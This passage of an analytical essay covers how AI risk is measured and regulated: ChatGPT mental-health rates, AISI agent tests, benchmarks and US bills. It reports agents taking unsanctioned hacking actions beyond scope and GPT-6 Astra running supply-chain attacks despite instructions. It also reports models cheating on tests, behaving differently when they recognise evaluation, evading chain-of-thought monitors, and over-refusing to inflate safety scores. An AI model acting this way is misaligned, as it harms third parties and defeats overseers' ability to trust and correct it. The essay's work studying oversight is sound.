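| 1 billion | 1.5 million | 0.12% |
| 1.2 billion | 1.8 million | 0.10% |

It would be hard to tell whether the rate had fallen that far. OpenAI wrote guides describing sensitive conversations, asked clinicians to review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag matches in real traffic. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably because the conversations are so rare. It also accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

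Suppose that 0.10% of users really show these signs. If the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, the reported rate will be 0.15%, and nearly half the people flagged will be false alarms. If OpenAI then reduced the wrongly flagged share to 0.02%, the reported rate would fall to 0.10%. If the number of users also grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion, the reported number of people would stay at 1.2 million, even though the true number had risen by half, from 800,000 to 1.2 million.

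OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates, and it cautioned in 2025 that later ones might not be comparable. In a later update, it described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and reported that a court had combined several lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding.

These rates do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will be suicidal or psychotic in any week, and a good answer might help them. OpenAI has more control over how the model responds than over its users' mental health. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that failed its standards by 65% for both groups. If the number of users then grew by half and nothing else changed, the number of poor responses would be 1.5 × 0.35, or about 53%, of what it had been. Total harm would then have fallen while use grew, as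 supporters of gradual release hope.

OpenAI published how much the rate of poor responses fell in real traffic but not the starting rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how many poor responses remain. The standard for a poor response is also somewhat uncertain, because clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Agents in British government tests

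Agents can act on other people's computers, so one run can harm people who never used the product. Some of the most detailed public figures on their behaviour come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team found that agents in a hacking test had taken action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run the test 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5:

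| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI says the agents came close to succeeding in several cases.

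The overall rate of 8% depends on which models AISI happened to test. Without the Mythos 5 runs, it would have been 1 in 79. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, about 25 would have included unsanctioned actions. The runs also weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent trials would, and the formula for failure-free miles, which assumes independence, would not apply to them.

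AISI later ran a pre-release simulation to test whether OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would carry out a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

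These percentages do not show how often the models would attack anyone in normal use, because AISI had again switched off the filters and chosen a scenario likely to bring out this kind of failure. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. The comparison between models, in which Astra did worse than either predecessor, is more informative than any single percentage because AISI put them through the same kind of test.

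### The same model on ordinary tasks

OpenAI's own simulation produced the opposite ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding-agent tasks drawn from the company's internal work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73 across 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

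Astra therefore looks about twice as safe as Sol in OpenAI's simulation and nearly five times as dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better on everyday work and worse on hard tasks that encourage rule-breaking. Its overall safety then depends on how often users give it such tasks.

Suppose an operator gives most of its agents ordinary coding tasks and a few of them tasks like AISI's. On these figures, Astra would cause fewer failures than Sol only if the AISI-like tasks made up less than about 0.3% of runs. The exact threshold is unreliable because this calculation treats a flag and a completed attack as equally bad and assumes that nobody has switched the filters back on. Even so, a small change in what people ask agents to do can reverse a comparison based on tens of thousands of runs.

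The total also doesn't show how the types of failure changed. Socket notes that Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for login credentials. A company worried mainly about stolen passwords might reasonably prefer Sol, the older model.

OpenAI's figures come from a simulation of its employees' work. Developers have published much less about how often agents misbehave when paying customers use them. For example, OpenAI described several failures of its long-running model in internal use but did not report the number of runs. Bengio and colleagues found a similar gap for AI-assisted crime, with many documented cases but limited systematic data on prevalence and severity.

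### A steady average with ten times the harm

Most companies that offer agents also offer a chatbot, and chatbot use can swamp agent runs in a combined figure. In this invented example, a company's chatbot stays equally safe for two years while its agents become twice as risky:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harms per chat | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
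| Agent runs | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harms per agent run | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected harms from chats | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harms from agents | 1 | 10 |
| Total expected harms | 2 | 20 |
| Harms per million uses | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The company could truthfully report that its products were as safe per use as the year before, although total harm had risen tenfold. The average stayed level because agent runs fell from 0.1% to 0.05% of uses while the risk per run doubled. Agents caused half of the harm in both years. If the company had served 30 million chats in year two instead of 10 million, the average would have fallen by a third, to 1.3 harms per million uses, even though total harm would have risen twentyfold.

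The company could prevent this by publishing separate figures for chats and agents, with totals for each. But each figure would then rest on fewer events, so chance would affect it more. Suppose the company observed one agent harm in year one and ten in year two. Even if the risk per run had not changed, there would be a 43% chance that no more than one of the eleven harms fell in the first year, because that year had far fewer runs. A regulator would therefore have little statistical evidence that the risk had doubled. The rise in total harm would be much clearer, and it matters more to the people affected.

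An average across agent runs can also hide the risk of a small group of them. If a developer averaged a million routine runs, such as sorting files, with a thousand runs that could change a bank's records, the result would reveal very little about the risk to the bank.

### Messages, users, runs and hours

The choice of unit can also change how risky a product looks. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. Such figures are easy to confuse. The heise online article *ChatGPT* reported the 0.15% of users who showed signs of suicidal planning as 0.15% of conversations, and so gave a total of 1.2 million conversations instead of 1.2 million people.

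Messages are a poor unit for measuring this kind of harm. If every user sent twice as many harmless messages, the rate per message would halve while the same number of people were in distress. Danger can also build up over a conversation. OpenAI says the signals can be "spread across messages", so someone who judges each message separately may miss them. Counting people is better here because people are the ones harmed, but it treats someone who asks one question the same as someone who talks to the chatbot all night.

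Counting an agent's actions has the same weakness as counting messages. OpenAI found with its long-running model that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company's monitoring system now examines entire runs.

Runs are a more natural unit, but they are getting longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI test from December in which agents had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders opposed them, so the result does not show that the models could take over any real company. But a run of that length is about 250 times as long as a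 ten-minute one, and an agent can do far more in it.

Measuring harm per hour of autonomous work would correct for run length, but newer models get more done in an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to solve the same network. If each successful run did the same damage, the damage per hour would be nearly three times as high for the newer model. Each of its runs also cost $168, compared with $429 for the older model, so an attacker with $10,000 could pay for 59 runs instead of 23. A rate per hour or per run would not reflect that increase in the number of runs.

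OpenAI reports that earlier models would give up when they met a restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying. The tenth hour of a difficult run may be more dangerous than the first. If so, a developer can't estimate the risk of a long run by multiplying the risk of a short one. For agents, the most useful report would probably give the number of runs, their length and the kind of access they had, instead of a single rate.

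Failures also need a consistent unit. AISI's July test produced 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, and AISI treated them as a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as 700 if a regulator counted every agent involved. A company could therefore report fewer failures by grouping them differently.

### Detection effort and the count of failures

The number of failures found also depends on how hard people look. AISI discovered its July incident through general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving its systems, rather than by watching the agents as they worked. It reviewed all 122 runs only after that. It is now auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. If the audit finds any, the failure count for those tests will rise even though the agents have not changed.

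Cheating in tests raises the same problem. AISI has found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results, but it can account only for the cheating it catches. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

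Anthropic ran a much larger search of its own records after finding four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during hacking tests. It scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although a review by something other than Claude might be preferable.

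All four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. The incident rate should therefore be calculated from the number of runs in which Claude could have done the same thing, which is probably far smaller than 9.2 million.

Wider monitoring can make a developer look worse, since a company that checked none of its agent runs would find no failures. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools. If a company went from checking a tenth of its agent runs to checking all of them, it would find about ten times as many failures even if the agents hadn't changed.

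A model can also become harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's failures but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often, which is about the difference OpenAI found on its internal tasks. There is no direct evidence that reduced monitorability explains that difference. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra also did better in other alignment tests. The improvement on ordinary tasks is probably at least partly real, but a count of flags can't show how much.

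## Testing models and regulating companies instead of counting compute

Instead of counting operations, a regulator could test what a model can do, or regulate any company above a certain size regardless of its models. More recent proposals would track how much of the work of building AI has been automated. Bills in Congress draw on all of these ideas. Each measure tracks the risk better than an operation count in at least one respect, but people can game it, and it can become less accurate over time.

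### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using training compute to pick out models for scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security, because developers can forecast it early. They would then use the model's abilities to decide whether the developer needs more safeguards before going ahead. They consider estimates of the risk itself a better basis for that decision in theory, but too unreliable for now.

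A model's abilities are a better proxy for risk than its training compute because they are more directly related to harm. A model that helps chemists design medicines may also help someone design a poison, however much compute it took to train. But testing the model doesn't show anything about the people who might misuse it or how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues would set thresholds by working backwards from the harm. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, such as how far a model may raise the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. It would then map the steps that lead to that outcome and look for the level of ability at which the risk passes the limit. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, and can also make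 a company unintentionally stricter about one danger than another.

On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework. The company said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking capabilities. A rule based on capability levels would work the same way whether a model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train.

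The federal government is also interested in this ability. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created what the law firm Buchanan calls a "voluntary vetting regime" for advanced models in its *AI Legislative Status*. The order provides for a classified cyber benchmark. Because the questions are secret, developers can't train models on them, but outside researchers can't check them for faults either. A developer that disputes its result will also find it hard to say why.

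### How test results go wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, turned out to both understate and overstate what models can do. In the test, a model tries to fix real faults in software, and automatic checks are then run on the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look weaker than they are. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which makes them look stronger than they are.

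Developers normally want high scores, which help to sell a model. Once a high score triggers expensive safeguards, they have a reason to want a low one, and they can get it without falsifying anything by giving the model less time, fewer attempts or no tools. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggested that changes like these can make a large difference. A high score therefore shows that a model has an ability (if it had not seen the answers), while a low score may only show that the testers did not try very hard. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer run the tests.

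A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report is becoming more common. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real runs but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it break its instructions in 2% of tests. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, they will see 0.5%, and the new model will look four times as safe although its behaviour in real use has not changed. Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem than tests of behaviour, because they fail in this way only if the model deliberately underperforms.

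Test results are also hard to interpret when models cheat. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if successful cheats count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Neither choice is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but it may have shown that it is good at getting around restrictions, which is one of the abilities that regulators worry about.

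If a law required extra safeguards for any model that could do a 40-hour task, Sol would be far below the threshold on the lower estimate and at nearly seven times the threshold on the higher one. If time horizons double every four months, the two estimates are about a year and a half of progress apart. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher estimate is not a firm measurement. Europe's rules, by comparison, call for developers to estimate training compute to within 30%.

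METR had this difficulty even though the model already existed and the specialists testing it had noticed the cheating. A capability threshold in law would therefore need a named test, rules for running and scoring it, and someone with the authority to replace it when it stops measuring capability reliably.

### Rules that follow the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. The rules would cover a company based on its spending on AI research, or perhaps its revenue. California already uses a revenue test to decide which companies have heavier duties, but only among those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A purely company-based rule would drop the compute condition.

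A rule based on a company's spending would cover the efficient models that a compute threshold misses. If Sam McCandlish is right that some of Anthropic's frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations, those models fall outside California's incident rules, but Anthropic would meet any plausible spending threshold. A company also could not escape the rule by distilling a small model from a large one or by moving operations from training to inference. A company-based rule also suits duties that have little to do with any single model, such as protecting computers from intruders or supervising agents that staff use internally. Such duties can matter before a model is released, since the models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

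The rule would miss a small team that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by training a free model further. It would also cover companies it isn't meant to regulate, such as a carmaker that could spend a billion dollars a year on automated driving without training a general-purpose model. Most proposals therefore keep some condition about the model, which brings back part of the problem the company test was supposed to solve.

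Companies can manipulate spending figures too, for example by booking research as product development. This is harder if the company also wants to impress investors with its research budget or claim tax relief on it. The largest developers are also unlikely to give up billions in revenue or research to avoid an audit. As with compute, manipulation is a more realistic worry for companies close to the spending threshold. Drift is slower but harder to avoid. A fixed sum of money buys more computing each year, so a company can build more capable models while staying below the threshold.

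### How the federal bills define their scope

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, combines both approaches. Its first test is the same as California's, 10^26 operations counted in the same way. Companies that pass it fall into tiers, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Company test, over the previous three years | Main duties added |
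|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

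An earlier draft from June applied the $50 million revenue floor to every frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. With the floor moved up a tier, a laboratory with no sales still has to report on its models and accidents. The sponsors argue that counting research spending spares small firms. One supporter, quoted in a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, said it lets "smaller innovators" build new technology instead of dealing with red tape.

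The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes one loophole by counting money spent on AI development however the company treats it for accounting or tax. But it also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company with enough revenue that had spent $990 million over three years could become a large developer by spending another $20 million on safety tests. Few companies will ever be in that position, but the bill's drafters could avoid the problem by leaving safety testing out of the total.

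The limit on revising the thresholds is a more serious weakness. The July text requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review them at least every two years, considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but allows the official only to *increase* them, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower them. The official could therefore release harmless models from the rules when computing got cheaper, but bringing in dangerous models that took less computing to train would need a new act of Congress. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal restricts revisions even more. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new compute-based definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

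FRONTIER defines critical incidents more broadly than California does. Its list includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify if the models had passed 10^26 operations, but outsiders don't know whether they had.

Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, would cover a developer of very large models if either its yearly AI revenue passed $500 million *or* its yearly AI research spending passed $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The following table applies several tests to four invented developers, assuming that "very large" means the 10^25 operations Anthropic has asked for.

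| Developer | 10^26 operations alone | $1 billion a year on AI research alone | FRONTIER, July text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: $20 billion revenue, $15 billion research, best model 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up: no revenue, $2 billion research, best model 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Lowest tier only | Covered |
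| Carmaker: $2 billion research, no general-purpose model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small team: $20 million research, best model 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

FRONTIER exempts the established company because the compute test comes first, and a company that fails it is exempt whatever its revenue or spending. The start-up avoids the heavier duties because the bill requires revenue as well as spending. Nvidia's export chips showed the same weakness in a rule with two conditions, since a chip could escape the rule by failing either one. Anthropic's proposal would cover the start-up because it requires revenue or spending, not both. Its lower compute threshold would cover the established company, at least until better algorithms bring frontier models below 10^25 as well.

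The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a new system for its first year, however capable it was. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Yet the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

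The two newest bills focus more on what happens once a developer is covered. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider SAFE the strongest of the three main bills and FRONTIER the least prescriptive. They add that most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

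When the sponsors announced SAFE on 19 November, they described its target as "frontier artificial intelligence" and gave no figure for compute, revenue or spending (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They said the law would adapt as the technology changed. MONITOR also depends heavily on what counts as an advanced model. A licence can delay a product for months, so an error in the definition would burden developers far more than an unnecessary report would under FRONTIER's lowest tier. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary of a revised FRONTIER that would let states keep stronger laws, but the new text had not appeared a week later.

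### Tracking how much research AI does

Some of the newest proposals focus on the speed of AI research rather than on models or companies. The worry is that AI systems will increasingly build their own successors, and that abilities will then grow faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's September 2026 release included an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

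Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate the work. The models may well have made mistakes, but a constant error rate cannot explain the rise. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with even 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% or more. Either Claude's role grew a great deal or the raters' standards changed between the two dates. An outside auditor could check whether the standards changed by having the same rater assess both months.

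The 26% is harder to interpret. Suppose a company has 100 projects, all led by people. If Claude takes over 26 of them, its share is 26%, and people have handed over a quarter of their work. Its share is also 26% if people keep all 100 and Claude starts another 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The company is then doing a third more research than before, which may matter more for the pace of progress. The share alone can't be used to distinguish these cases or to judge whether Claude's projects were important.

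A rule based on the index would also change companies' incentives. For now, a company selling AI may be happy to report that its product does a quarter of the company's research. If a government limited that share, the same company would want a low number, and it could get one by assigning a person to approve each of Claude's decisions, even though each approval might take seconds. An auditor would need to check how often people changed or rejected what Claude proposed.

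Several proposals would still give government a role in overseeing the pace of research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, monitor how far AI systems develop later models on their own. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Monitoring gives companies less reason to distort their figures than a limit would, so the index is likely to stay more accurate under this bill than under the stricter ones.

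Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would go further and let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. A limit on capability growth needs a way to measure growth, and METR's range for a single model suggests that such measurements would be open to much dispute. A limit on inputs would be easier to check, but compute is the most convenient input to count.

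Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November include a simpler rule, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Regulators could easily count the days and wouldn't have to work out who led which project, but they would have to define "new". A company that improved one model a little every week could argue that it never had a new one, so the rule would need a test for how much change restarts the waiting period. It would also need inspectors who could see what happens inside the company, since the use it restricts is internal.

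### Deciding whom to test before a model exists

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good argument against relying on capability tests alone, because nobody can test a model before it exists. By the time results arrive, the developer has finished training, and its staff may already be using the model or someone may have stolen it. Anyone who wants safeguards in place earlier must use developers' plans to decide which training runs need them. Amodei, for example, wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, and such a rule has to specify which training runs it covers.

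The reply has less force against company-based rules, because a regulator can also know a company's revenue and research spending before a training run. But a large company trains many models, most of them small experiments, and its accounts do not show which runs deserve attention, whereas planned compute does, at least roughly. A regulator could use revenue and research spending to decide which companies to watch, then require each of them to report its largest planned runs and any smaller run it expects to match its best model. The second requirement relies on the company's own forecast, which an evaluator could compare with the test results afterwards.

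This would handle McCandlish's efficient models better than a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. It would still miss a small developer with an unusually good method, because the developer's budget and operation count would both look harmless. A regulator could find such a model only by testing it after release, and if the developer had published the weights, it would be too late to recall them.

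## Measuring safety directly

Capability tests and company rules help a regulator decide whom to examine, but they don't show how safe a model is. Researchers have built hundreds of benchmarks to measure safety directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a higher score on a safety benchmark is supposed to mean a safer model. However, many of these scores rise with training compute.

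### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They put the models' results on 12 ability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and used this as the score. It gives more weight to benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones, and it captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

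They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
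|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
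| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety benchmarks track capability at least as closely as a typical ability benchmark does. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

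Small choices in scoring can greatly change how closely a safety measure tracks accuracy. Researchers often use the Brier score to test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

The WMDP result supports Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a first filter, because the models' ranking by training compute nearly matched their ranking by hazardous knowledge. But the result covers only open models available in 2024, and the relationship may not hold as training methods change.

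Ren and colleagues want the creators of new safety benchmarks to publish how strongly scores correlate with capability and to look for properties that scale alone does not improve. They also want developers to claim progress on safety only when they have improved it relative to other abilities. A low correlation alone does not make a benchmark good, since a test scored by coin flips would also have one.

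adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called shash42 objected to the method. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety work, so the two could rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a cause and called them a starting point. In any case, a high correlation does not make an improvement unreal. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, though the developer may have done nothing extra for safety.

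Such correlations can also be unstable in small samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models tested, the ability to recognize harmless records correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Later attempts to separate the two

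TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separately measured honesty, meaning whether a model's statements match what the model treats as true. It used neutral questions to find what each model consistently treated as true, then gave the model a reason to say something else and counted a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A later test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest.

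MASK can be gamed too, because an evasive answer does not count as a lie. A model that always gave evasive answers under pressure would get a perfect honesty score.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that safety is hard to reduce to one number. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the differences in scores, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering innocent requests that look suspicious. If most of the benchmarks in a set test refusal, a developer could therefore raise its model's average score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

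A single number is easier to defend as a measure of capability than of safety. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' benchmark scores.

A trivial strategy can do well on a badly scored test. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model calling every R-Judge record "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. This is because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the measure gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record.

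Still, better-chosen tests can rank models differently on safety than on capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, describes an index that averages six tests of risky behaviour, including MASK. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on capability but ninth on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second on capability and first on safety. Because the index is an average, its ranking depends on which tests the center includes.

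Most benchmarks also leave out how often a situation arises and how much harm a failure would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Scoring by severity is also rare among the 40 benchmarks for AI agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

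Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is in real use. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm in one benchmark and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05% of requests in a sample of real conversations, and sexual content made up 5.93%. The formula implies that the model would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and 9,000 sexual ones in every million requests of all kinds. The paper prints about 1,200 for the second figure, which does not follow from its inputs. The corrected figure is roughly 800 times the first, a difference that readers could not work out from the refusal rates alone. The calculation omits severity, so the more common failure is not necessarily the worse one.

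### Expert time needed to defeat safeguards

AISI, the British government's testing body, measures how long its experts need to find a way around a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. They had found weaknesses in every system they had tested.

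This is more informative than a refusal rate because it shows roughly how much effort an attack takes. A fortyfold increase would put off many casual attackers. But seven hours is only one working day, and once someone finds a method, they can share it with others, who may then need only minutes. The figure also does not cover harm that a model causes without a malicious user.

A developer that knew how the testers worked could train its model to resist their usual methods while leaving it vulnerable to others. It could also make the model refuse most questions about biology. Testers can guard against both by changing their methods and by reporting how many legitimate requests the model refuses. Even if no developer games the test, the figure will change if better tools help attackers work faster, so testers need to retest older models periodically.

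OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't report how many hours a skilled team needs to invent a new attack. OpenAI also checked Astra against attacks found in earlier testing, though resisting old attacks is weaker evidence than a measure of that time would be.

### Incidents and near misses

Incident figures come closest to measuring harm itself, but many lack a denominator. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) cites 362 documented AI incidents, a count that draws on the AI Incident Database.

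Like wider monitoring, better reporting can make the figure look worse even when it has a denominator. Suppose a company makes a million agent runs a year and has 100 near misses, of which its staff report 10%. The next year it prevents some of them and makes reporting easier. Near misses fall to 60, but staff now report half of them:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
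| Actual near misses | 100 | 60 |
| Share that staff report | 10% | 50% |
| Reported near misses | 10 | 30 |

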